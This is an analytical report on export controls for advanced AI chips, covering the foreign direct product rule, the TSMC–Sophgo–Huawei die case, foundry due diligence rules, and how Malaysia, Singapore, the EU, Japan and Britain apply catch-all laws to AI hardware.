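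Cloud companies would do most of the work of checking customers. Tan expected this to raise their costs and cut their revenue, and doubted that the checks would always succeed. A Chinese company can rent through an anonymous shell company, hide its location, or spread its work over several data centers. The rule on linked sites covers work spread over several data centers only if they are networked together. If one laboratory rents from five unconnected cloud companies, none of them can see how much computing power it rents in total.

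Tan also doubted that BIS, already stretched by its controls on hardware, could supervise cloud computing. Data centers might respond by buying Chinese chips, which they could get without answering American questions about their customers, although Chinese manufacturers had few to spare for export. The US government could also lose some of the intelligence on foreigners that it can collect from American cloud companies. This loss is less of a concern when a Chinese company moves its computing from Malaysia to Virginia, where American agencies could see more of what it does.

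Companies had no formal chance to raise such points before BIS, under the Trump administration, issued the 132-page rule to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, although they can comment until January 19, 2027. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, had complained that the Biden administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule without formally consulting the industry.

AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that, the day after the announcement, two Singapore ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details.

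Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warned that closer scrutiny of the chips could slow the industry's growth. The government told data centers to comply with the US rule but asked Washington to explain the license requirements and how the rule affects data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). It would notify 117 approved data center projects once the United States officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

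On December 1 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The five-country requirement does nearly the opposite, because a Japanese-owned data center in Johor needs that license to get its chips, while an American-owned one doesn't.

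## Foreign-made chips and the duty placed on foundries

BIS can require a license for a chip going to Norway or Malaysia only if the chip is "subject to the EAR", meaning it falls under US jurisdiction. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. A chip can go from Taiwan to a server factory and then to a data center without entering the United States. If US jurisdiction covered only goods from the United States and foreign goods with a large share of American parts, the end-use and end-user controls would miss most AI chips.

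The foreign direct product rule fills this gap by bringing a foreign-made item under American law because of the technology, software or equipment used to make it. The weapons regimes' catch-alls have no equivalent. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, Germany can stop a German company from selling a pump to a nerve agent plant, but it has no authority over a Taiwanese company that makes the same pump on German machine tools.

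### From American tools to a Taiwanese chip

The version of the rule for AI chips is in section 734.9(h) of the EAR. It puts a chip under US jurisdiction if the chip meets three tests:

1. **Production.** The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as a chip design program, or it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself the product of American technology or software.
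2. **Product.** The chip meets the technical description in 3A090, or the item is a computer or other listed product containing such chips.
3. **Destination.** The chip is going somewhere the rule covers. In October 2022 that meant China. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope while rescinding most of the rest.

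Nearly every advanced AI chip passes the production test. BIS wrote in January 2025 that making a chip that exceeds the thresholds without American technology, software and tools was "extremely challenging". But a chip that passes all three tests doesn't necessarily need a license. TSMC can ship an H100 to a German bank without one, because the ordinary chip rules don't require a license for Germany. If the bank's parent company is in Shanghai, the headquarters rule requires a license.

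Other versions of the rule apply when certain companies take part in the deal. Footnotes on the Entity List mark these companies. Footnote 1 marks Huawei, which BIS listed in 2019, and footnote 4 marks companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. These versions of the rule can cover chips too slow to fall under 3A090.

US export controls can apply before a chip is made. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) explains how they apply to a chip designed by a Chinese company. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip with American software and emails the design file to a foundry in Taiwan. The file is probably subject to the EAR because of the software, so the company likely needs a US license to send it out of China. If the foundry then makes the chip on American equipment, it likely needs another license to send the chip to China. Huawei's involvement at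 any stage can also require a license.

### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after the United States tightened the footnote 1 rule. In October 2024 the public learned that Huawei had TSMC silicon anyway. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor that combines several dies (bare pieces of silicon) in one package. One of the dies came from TSMC, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2025), a reprint of a Reuters report.

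The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Clarke points out in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so checking the customer's name would have found nothing.

TechSpot, citing Reuters' unnamed sources, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo after sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC, and that Sophgo passed the designs on. In a statement quoted by TMTPost, Sophgo said it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it.

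The physical evidence is hard to reconcile with that denial. An ordinary part can be resold several times without its maker knowing, but a die like this has little use outside a processor designed around it. Still, the match doesn't show what anyone at TSMC knew.

TSMC knew that its customer was Chinese, and it knew the manufacturing process, the size of the die and the number it was making. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips matching the design, most of which probably went to Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post. TSMC had good reason to ask who would use the chips, because a fairly small company with roots in cryptocurrency mining was ordering so many expensive AI dies.

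TSMC might still not have learned the chip's speed. BIS acknowledged that a foundry's contract may bar it from analyzing a customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance. Since October 2023 BIS had told foundries to treat a chip as suspicious if the finished product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. But another company may add the memory later, and BIS had since concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the thresholds.

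The government could make either of two cases against TSMC. If the dies met the description in 3A090, TSMC needed a license to send them to Sophgo in China, whoever the final customer was. If they didn't, the government would have to rely on the footnote in Huawei's Entity List entry and show that TSMC knew Huawei was involved.

The United States responded before it had settled that question. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

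In April 2025 Reuters' sources said TSMC itself could be fined $1 billion or more, since the penalty can be up to twice the value of the illegal sales. At the time, it was unclear how or when the matter would be resolved (Cao 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping Huawei more than $1.1 billion in hard drives. In June 2026 the German company Bosch faced a $36 million penalty over $72 million in sales to Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). A $1 billion fine would be much larger than either, and it would fall on a company that the United States relies on to make its own AI chips.

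### Presuming the worst about a chip

In January 2025 BIS also issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It covers logic chips, the kind that process data, made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process, or with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes it is a top-tier 3A090.a chip for data centers.

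This presumption is usually false because ordinary phone and laptop processors use the same manufacturing processes, so the rule provides three ways to overcome it. The November 2026 rule closed two of them to many designers (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a Korean trade press article).

| Who vouches for the chip | What overcomes the presumption | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
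| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or it qualifies as "authorized" | Still open |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside D:5 and Macau, and attests that the transistor count is under the limit | Closed if the designer or its ultimate parent is in D:1, D:4, D:5 or one of the five added countries |
| A packaging company | BIS has approved the packager, which attests that the count is under the limit | Closed in the same cases |

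BIS started with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. The only other designers that could vouch for their chips were "authorized" ones, which had headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country and no Chinese parent. Foundries that made chips for authorized designers had to send BIS quarterly reports on what they sold, with a vetting form that covered, for example, whether anyone seemed to be overpaying. Since April 13, 2026, a designer has had to apply for approval to count as authorized, and the status lasts only 180 days from the application.

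The limit for the other two routes is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. To estimate the count, the foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter. If a process fits 100 million and the die measures 280 square millimeters, the count is 28 billion. (An H100 has 80 billion.)

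A chip with 28 billion transistors is under the limit, but a customer could have another company put two of them in one package, for a total of 56 billion. A foundry that ships bare dies never sees the finished product. The rule therefore counts the transistors in the whole package, and the count must come from a foundry that does its own packaging or from an approved packager. BIS initially approved 24 packagers, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

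Where a license requirement applies, the presumption lets the government enforce the foundry rule by showing that the foundry used an advanced process and shipped the chip without a license. The government doesn't need internal emails like those in the Cadence case. The foundry then has to show that one of the three routes applied. If it has no attestation and the designer is neither approved nor authorized, believing its customer is not a defense. Unlike an is-informed letter, the presumption binds every foundry, Samsung and Intel as well as TSMC.

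The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order even if no one had discovered Huawei's involvement. A designer headquartered in China can't be approved or authorized, so TSMC would have needed a transistor count for the finished package. If Sophgo had sent the dies to a packager that BIS hadn't approved, TSMC would have had to apply for a license.

The rule still relies on trust, but mainly in companies that BIS has vetted. If an approved designer lies about a chip's speed, the foundry may ship it in good faith. BIS can remove the designer from the list, though by then the chips may be in China.

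### The gap in 2026 and how BIS narrowed it

The presumption determines how BIS classifies a chip, but another rule has to require a license for that class of chip. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule imposed that requirement on top-tier chips worldwide. When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce that rule, it also weakened the foundry rule.

Suppose a new design company in Singapore ordered AI chips from a Taiwanese foundry in early 2026. The foundry could accept that the chips were top-tier and argue that it needed no license to send them to Singapore. If the company secretly had a Chinese parent, the headquarters rule would require a license, but the government would again have to argue that the foundry knew about the parent or should have found out.

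Kessler received a letter dated July 17, 2026, posted online by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complaining that this loophole "remains open today". The letter quoted a report that the gap might be letting "an unknown number of high-end semiconductors" reach Beijing. Kessler had testified that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would be illegal. This was correct but incomplete, because the foundry rule was supposed to work even when the foundry couldn't recognize a front company.

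Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS in a letter to make clear that the foundry rule remained in effect, according to the committee's August press release, *Moolenaar* (2026). He also asked for a briefing by the end of the month on whether BIS had found any chips diverted because foundries weren't following the rule.

The November rule brought back a license requirement for the restricted country groups and extended it to the five added countries, including Singapore. The foundry in the example now needs a license to send the chips to Singapore unless BIS has approved the designer. According to the trade press article, the rule targets Chinese investors who set up a disguised company in Southeast Asia, split a design into chips below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

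The change also affects designers who have nothing to do with AI. A Malaysian company might design a television chip with 4 billion transistors, far too few for an advanced AI chip. If a foundry makes it with a 12-nanometer process, the presumption applies, and the foundry can no longer overcome it by showing how few transistors the chip has. Either the Malaysian company has to get BIS's approval, or the foundry has to apply for a license.

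Chinese designers appear to be worse off. They have lost the two routes that depend on a transistor count, and they were never eligible for the approved list. If BIS kept that exclusion, a foreign foundry now needs a license to send a Chinese company even a modest phone or car chip made with an advanced process. This goes well beyond the original goal of stopping AI chips.

A front company in a country outside these groups may still be able to get chips without a license. BIS doesn't require a license for top-tier chips going to Chile, for example, so the presumption alone doesn't seem to trigger a license requirement there. The government would have to show that the foundry knew about the Chinese parent.

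BIS kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets chips go to private companies outside Country Group D:5 and Macau for development, production or storage, as long as those companies don't have a parent in those places. The exception matters to the chip industry in Southeast Asia because without it, Nvidia's suppliers could need a license each time they sent a die to a Malaysian packaging plant. Since January 2025, top-tier chips have qualified only if an approved or authorized company designed them.

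### When using a Huawei chip breaks American law

A data center that finds the American rules too burdensome could buy Chinese chips instead. BIS tried to discourage this in May 2025 with its guidance on General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing of an export violation connected with it. The guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but its presumption of a violation covers any chip at the 3A090 level from a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

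This reasoning applies the foreign direct product rule to the chip's earlier transfers. Such a chip probably needed a US license when the designer sent out the design file and another when the factory delivered the chip. If nobody obtained those licenses, people who later buy or use the chip can also violate the rules. A Malaysian company that buys an Ascend 910B and runs it in Johor could break American law without dealing with any American.

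BIS advises anyone who wants to use such a chip to ask the supplier whether it has the necessary licenses. BIS makes an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to find out what it can do, for instance by taking it apart, as TechInsights did. Crowell & Moring thinks the presumption is hard to overcome in practice, though possible in principle, and notes that the usual license exceptions for AI chips don't help.

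The argument that a chip was made in violation of export controls is strongest for an Ascend 910B containing a TSMC die, since investigators can trace that die to a particular factory and order. For a chip made entirely in China, BIS has to infer the violation from the likely use of American design software or equipment. The inference is reasonable, but a buyer in Johor can't check it, and neither Huawei nor its factory has much reason to hand over the records.

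BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. The agency soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them. China's Ministry of Commerce acknowledged the new wording but still called the measure discriminatory. On May 21 the ministry warned that any organization or person who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be violating Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company with business in both countries could therefore be punished in the United States for using the chips and in China for refusing them because of the guidance.

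### Objections to the reach

Foundries complain that they have to answer for chips whose design files they may not be allowed to open, and for what other companies do with the dies afterward. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's association, sent BIS comments and questions on specific provisions of the foundry rule that March. In Korea, the worry since November has been lost business. Samsung and five other Korean companies are among the 24 approved packagers, and 이 writes that the designers who used the transistor-count routes were mainly smaller ones without approved status.

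BIS answered the complaint about burden when it issued the rule. Foundries had asked for clearer guidance, and they can verify a process node and a transistor count. Few companies can make chips this advanced, so it is easier to collect reports from them than from all their customers. BIS also expected designers in Taiwan and allied countries, who account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, to continue without licenses. This was a good answer in January 2025, although it offered little to a small designer in Singapore. It is weaker now because designers in Taiwan and allied countries need BIS's approval to keep working without licenses.

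Allied governments object to the United States controlling foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and Britain and France ordered companies to honor their contracts. The administration lifted the controls that November. The same legal objection applies to chips. Taiwan regulates its own exports, and it isn't obvious that the United States gains authority over everything a foundry makes with a machine it bought from California years ago.

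The United States replies that these chips depend on American technology and could help China build weapons, so it has a legitimate interest in where they go. It has also offered allies exemptions from some rules. The direct product rule that BIS issued for chipmaking equipment in December 2024 exempts exports from listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that BIS expects to apply their own controls. Allies can also oppose American controls. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

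A foundry that replaced all its American tools would escape the production test, and each new restriction gives foundries another reason to try. TSMC would find this very hard, and it would still want Nvidia and Apple as customers. Chinese factories have more to gain, because the United States already denies them much of the equipment they want.

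## Whether other countries' catch-all laws reach AI chips

American export law may still apply to an AI server after it reaches Malaysia, but American officials can't inspect shipments at a Malaysian port or arrest resellers there. They need the local government to do that, and it acts under its own laws. Many governments have catch-all controls aimed at weapons. Malaysia has tried to apply its own to AI chips, but Singapore, which had a similar problem, charged its suspects with fraud.

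### Malaysia's chip permit

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance American AI chips required a permit, effective immediately. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's catch-all provision. The ministry said the requirement was meant to "close regulatory gaps" while it considered adding the chips to the control list (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*, 2025).

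The legal text is narrower than the announcement. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) uses the same thresholds as the American entry 3A090, including the TPP of 4,800, and covers chips from any country. An exporter must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead, but only if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activity.

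Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur wants to send 100 H100 servers to an internet company in Shenzhen that will train a chatbot on them. Under the directive's wording, the reseller doesn't have to notify anyone. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, gives the same interpretation. If the buyer is China's National University of Defense Technology, the reseller probably does have to notify, even if the servers are for weather forecasts. The United States has publicly linked the university's supercomputers to nuclear weapons work, so the reseller has grounds to suspect that the buyer is engaged in a restricted activity.

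Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, an exporter fills in an assessment form whenever a chip meets the thresholds or the exporter can't tell whether it does. The exporter states on the form who the end user is and whether it is a military body, and officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. The guideline doesn't mention suspicion, and this procedure makes the measure work much like an ordinary list control.

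A cautious exporter will file the form. One who doesn't and is taken to court could argue that a guideline can't create a duty that section 12 lacks. That argument matters because an individual who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit.

The directive also requires permit applicants to attach a re-export license from the country of origin, which for Nvidia's chips is normally the United States. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But if its officials refuse a permit because the United States hasn't licensed the shipment, the effect is much the same as enforcing the American controls.

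Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the measure in July 2026. The WTO's database entry, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still describes the chips as unlisted, a year after the ministry said it was reviewing the list. Malaysia justified the restriction partly by UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution is a reasonable basis for stopping a sale to a weapons laboratory but a poor one for stopping a sale to the chatbot company. In August 2025 MITI (2025) used section 12 again, for items that can serve nuclear or missile programs, which is a much more natural use of the section.

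### What Malaysia has enforced

Malaysian police began investigating alleged chip diversion in April 2025, three months before the directive, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). In November 2026 the United States put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over suspected diversion to China. MITI and Malaysian customs then began checking whether chips that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, had imported were still in the country. A deputy minister promised parliament a review of shipments under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). None of these announcements mentioned a prosecution under section 12.

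Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import AI chips, so officials have trouble knowing where to look. If a smuggler skips the export form, the ministry has no permit record of the chips entering or leaving the country. On December 1, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained to parliament that Malaysia couldn't enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were. His government had asked Washington for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

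The government has also told the operators of 117 approved data center projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven blacklisted companies. In effect, Malaysia has adopted part of the American Entity List for its own data centers. This step may matter more than the permit requirement, which covers only chips that leave or pass through the country, because a Chinese company that rents computing power in Johor doesn't export anything from Malaysia.

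### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Singapore's catch-all is even narrower. The *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) defines a "relevant activity" as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them. Exporters of unlisted goods need a permit if customs officials have notified them of such a use, or if they know or suspect it. Ordinary military use doesn't count, so a company that knowingly sent unlisted servers to a Chinese tank factory would not trigger the clause.

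In February 2025, after an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the American suppliers Dell and Super Micro about where the servers would end up. The case involved $390 million of transactions, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025).

Two of the men ran Aperia International, one as chief executive and the other as head of sales. In April 2026 prosecutors charged its chief financial officer too. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), the three executives allegedly conspired to tell Dell, falsely, that Aperia would be the end user of the servers. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

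To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that the executives lied to Dell. They don't have to trace the servers to China or show that anyone used them for a weapon, as they would under a catch-all.

It also suits the way the trade works. Nvidia books 22 percent of its sales to companies in Singapore, by one figure that the foreign minister discussed in parliament, but only about 1 percent of the chips physically arrive there. Singapore customs can't inspect a server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia, but prosecutors may still be able to charge someone who lied about it from an office in Singapore.

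But a fraud charge requires a deceived seller, and the executives would have deceived nobody if Dell had known the truth and shipped anyway. A company that bought servers intending to use them itself, then resold them to China two years later, wouldn't have lied to Dell. The charge also depends indirectly on American law. Dell asks for the end user's name largely because American rules make it risky not to, and a buyer who wants to hide the destination then has to lie.

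Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, which began in February 2025, similarly concerns possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

Singapore's government could control AI chips without reading its catch-all more broadly. The Act lets a minister list any goods that have both military and non-military uses, and AI chips clearly qualify. The government has chosen not to control them as a matter of policy. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025), the foreign minister pointed out that 200 countries could each issue their own export rules. He said Singapore enforces the controls agreed by the multilateral regimes but has no legal duty to enforce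 those set by individual countries. Singapore does expect companies to take foreign rules into account, and the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) adds that Singapore's customs service helps American investigators as far as Singapore law permits.

### Three articles of the EU regulation

The European Union's current regulation, 2021/821, gives member states more ways to control exports. Chips on its common control list already need a license, and Articles 4, 9 and 10 deal with goods that are not on the list.

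Article 4 carries over the catch-all from the 2000 regulation. The parts that could apply to AI chips cover weapons of mass destruction and military use in a country under an arms embargo. "Military use" mostly means building the goods into a weapon or using them as equipment to develop, make or maintain one. A server used to design a military drone might qualify, but one used to summarize reports for a general probably wouldn't.

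It is doubtful that the military part of Article 4 applies to China at all. The regulation counts only arms embargoes that rest on certain formal decisions, such as a Council decision or a binding UN resolution. The embargo on China rests on a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square.

Article 9 lets a member state add items to a national list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to control some advanced chipmaking machines. A member state could list AI chips in the same way, and its exporters would then need a license even if no one had shown a weapons purpose.

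Article 10 lets one member state require a license for an item that another has listed. If the Netherlands listed the H100 and a German reseller had an order from a worrying customer in Chengdu, German officials could require a license by informing the reseller that the chips may be intended for a use that threatens public security, even though Germany had not listed the chip. Within the EU, this partly closes the gap that lets a buyer refused in one country try the next. Article 10 fits AI chips better than Article 4 does, because "public security" is much broader than a weapons program. But a member state has to list the chips first, and officials in the exporter's country have to hear about the order.

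There is no well-known case of a member state stopping an AI chip under any of these articles. Notices to exporters under Articles 4 and 10 are usually private, so there may have been cases that were never made public.

### Japan and Britain

Japan changed its catch-all in October 2025. Previously, a company exporting unlisted goods that might go into conventional weapons needed a license for most destinations only if the government had warned it. For certain more sensitive goods, it now also needs one if its own checks find such a use. The government can now also warn companies about exports bound for close partners such as Germany, in case the goods will be sent on to another country. Both changes should help against smuggling through third countries. But the controls still cover only weapons uses, so a Tokyo company selling servers for a commercial chatbot has nothing to report.

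Since May 2022, British officials have been able to require a license for most unlisted goods that may be for China's armed forces, police or security services, whatever those bodies plan to do with them. They could therefore block the export of a server meant to summarize a Chinese general's reports.

The table compares what these laws can do about an AI chip that is on no control list.

| Law | Weapons of mass destruction | Other military use in China | Commercial AI training in China |
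|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, section 12 | Yes | Not on the directive's wording | No on the directive's wording, but the guideline asks for a form |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| EU, Article 10 | Yes, if another member lists the chip | Yes, on the same condition | Only if officials see a threat to public security or human rights |
| Japan | Yes | For conventional weapons | No |
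| Britain | Yes | Yes, once officials notify the exporter | No |

### Why ordinary AI training escapes

As the last column shows, the common obstacle is that the chips don't indicate what a general-purpose model is for. This also limited BIS's May 2025 policy statement. A pump that resists nerve agent precursors at least suggests a few possible uses, but an order for 5,000 AI chips shows only that the buyer wants a lot of computing power, as every large technology company does.

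Officials have somewhat more latitude than exporters because they can act on the possibility of weapons use. If German intelligence learned that a Chinese cloud company rented servers to a missile institute, officials could stop a sale to that company even if the seller didn't know about the institute. The catch-all therefore works about as well for AI chips as for pumps, blocking sales to one suspicious customer at a time. It can't support a general policy of limiting China's computing power, because officials would have to claim to suspect every Chinese buyer.

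The United States got around this by dropping the purpose requirement and basing its controls on where a customer's parent company is located. Other governments could do the same with an ordinary control list and a list of destinations. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* raised the question of whether Malaysia would police sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. Section 12 gives Malaysia little basis for doing so. Adding the chips to its control list would provide a clear basis, but it would also mean openly joining an American policy against one of Malaysia's main trading partners. A clause about weapons of mass destruction is easier to defend to the Chinese government.

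### A shared clause on computing

A multilateral rule would solve much of this problem for Singapore, which already enforces the controls that the multilateral export control regimes agree on. If the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, adopted a clause on advanced computing, Singapore could apply it without appearing to follow US orders.

The regimes decide by consensus, however, and Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that in 2023 the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group each failed, for the second year running, to agree even on a public statement after their annual meetings. All four regimes still made at least small updates to their control lists, so the technical work had not stopped. But Russia is very unlikely to approve a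 clause that would restrict computing power for itself and its main partner, China. China also has a veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The Australia Group is also an unlikely place for a useful new clause, although Brockmann writes that it has been the most consistent of the regimes at agreeing on list changes. Its catch-all already covers a chip for training a model to design pathogens as weapons. A new clause would add something only if it went beyond chemical and biological weapons, which would put it outside the group's remit.

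Former officials and researchers, mostly American, have therefore proposed a fifth regime without Russia. A handful of places, including the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, supply most of what a factory needs to make an advanced AI chip, so an agreement among them could govern first sales fairly well. It would do less to control resales. The missile regime sent outreach missions to Singapore and Malaysia in 2023 because neither is a member, and a new regime of chip producers would probably leave them out too, even though their governments would have to stop servers on their way to China.

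Critics of such an expansion worry that it would weaken the regimes' legitimacy. China and several developing countries already complain at the United Nations that the regimes hold back peaceful trade, and members such as Brazil share some of that concern. The regimes' best answer has been that they restrict weapons, not development. A clause on computing power would weaken that answer, because most of the trade it restricted would be peaceful. It would also revive the method of COCOM, the Cold War committee that aimed its controls at a particular bloc. Brockmann and Héau point out that the Wassenaar Arrangement was a deliberate move away from this. Countries that came to see the regimes as a tool against China might then cooperate less on controlling nerve agents and centrifuges, which would be a serious loss to accept in order to slow the development of some chatbots.

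Supporters can reply that the regimes have widened their scope before. The Australia Group began with chemical weapons, added biological weapons in 1991 and later added terrorism. The EU's 2021 regulation also goes beyond missiles, with a catch-all for unlisted surveillance technology that a government may use for repression. They can also argue that inaction by the regimes would be worse for legitimacy, because Washington would go on applying its own law to chips in Malaysia, which has no vote on American rules.

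The reply works well for a clause about military use, which would extend Britain's rule to more countries and which governments could defend in the same terms as the existing controls. But it works badly for a rule based on the nationality of a customer's parent company, because that rule doesn't depend on anything the customer has done or plans to do. A separate group of countries could adopt the nationality rule without involving the weapons regimes, but Singapore might well regard that as a set of unilateral controls.

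## What governments can see, and what the record shows

BIS learns about end users and end uses from license applications, customs records, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers, and each covers only part of the trade.

### Where the information comes from

License applications give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the most detail, because the applicant has to name the buyer, the goods and their purpose. They don't cover exports by smugglers, who don't apply for licenses. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

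Export declarations cover many more shipments. Companies file them when goods leave the United States, and BIS staff search them for odd buyers and routes. But they don't cover servers that never enter the United States.

Foreign customs records can fill some of that gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

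Intelligence agencies and allied governments supply names of suspicious buyers, but the information doesn't always reach the officials who need it. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website. *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (GAO 2025) found that few officials at the Defense and Energy Departments could open the site, and Energy officials didn't always know that a report on a buyer existed. Some reviewers had recommended denying an application just to start the formal dispute process, in which everyone sees the full file.

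Insiders can know more than any of these officials. Singapore's server fraud case began with an anonymous tip, and Cadence employees knew who the company's hidden customer was. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower program for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). The bill still needed House approval.

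### One end-use check

Suppose a California company ships 64 servers, each with eight H100s, to a cloud company in Johor, and BIS wants to check whether the servers are still there. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how such a check works.

First, a specialist has to pick this shipment out of millions of records. Specialists did this largely by hand, with spreadsheets, and a senior BIS official compared it to "finding a needle in a haystack". The specialists had no common method. One searched the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back as far as five years.

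BIS then notifies the Malaysian government, the cloud company or both, and an export control officer based at an American embassy or consulate arranges a visit. In Johor, the officer can count the servers, compare their serial numbers with the invoice, take photographs and ask what the machines are for.

The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the company is using the servers as the rules and any license allow. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as missing servers. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or couldn't be found.

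Back in the United States, the specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor decides the final rating. After an unfavorable check, the specialist should open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list. A company with an unverified rating also goes on the watch list, and BIS may add it to the public Unverified List to warn exporters that the agency couldn't vouch for it.

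A favorable result establishes that 64 servers with the right serial numbers were in Johor that day, but not that they will be there next month, and it reveals very little about the computing done on them. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. A visit verifies location fairly well. To identify the users, the officer could ask for the list of tenants, but would then have to find out who owns each one.

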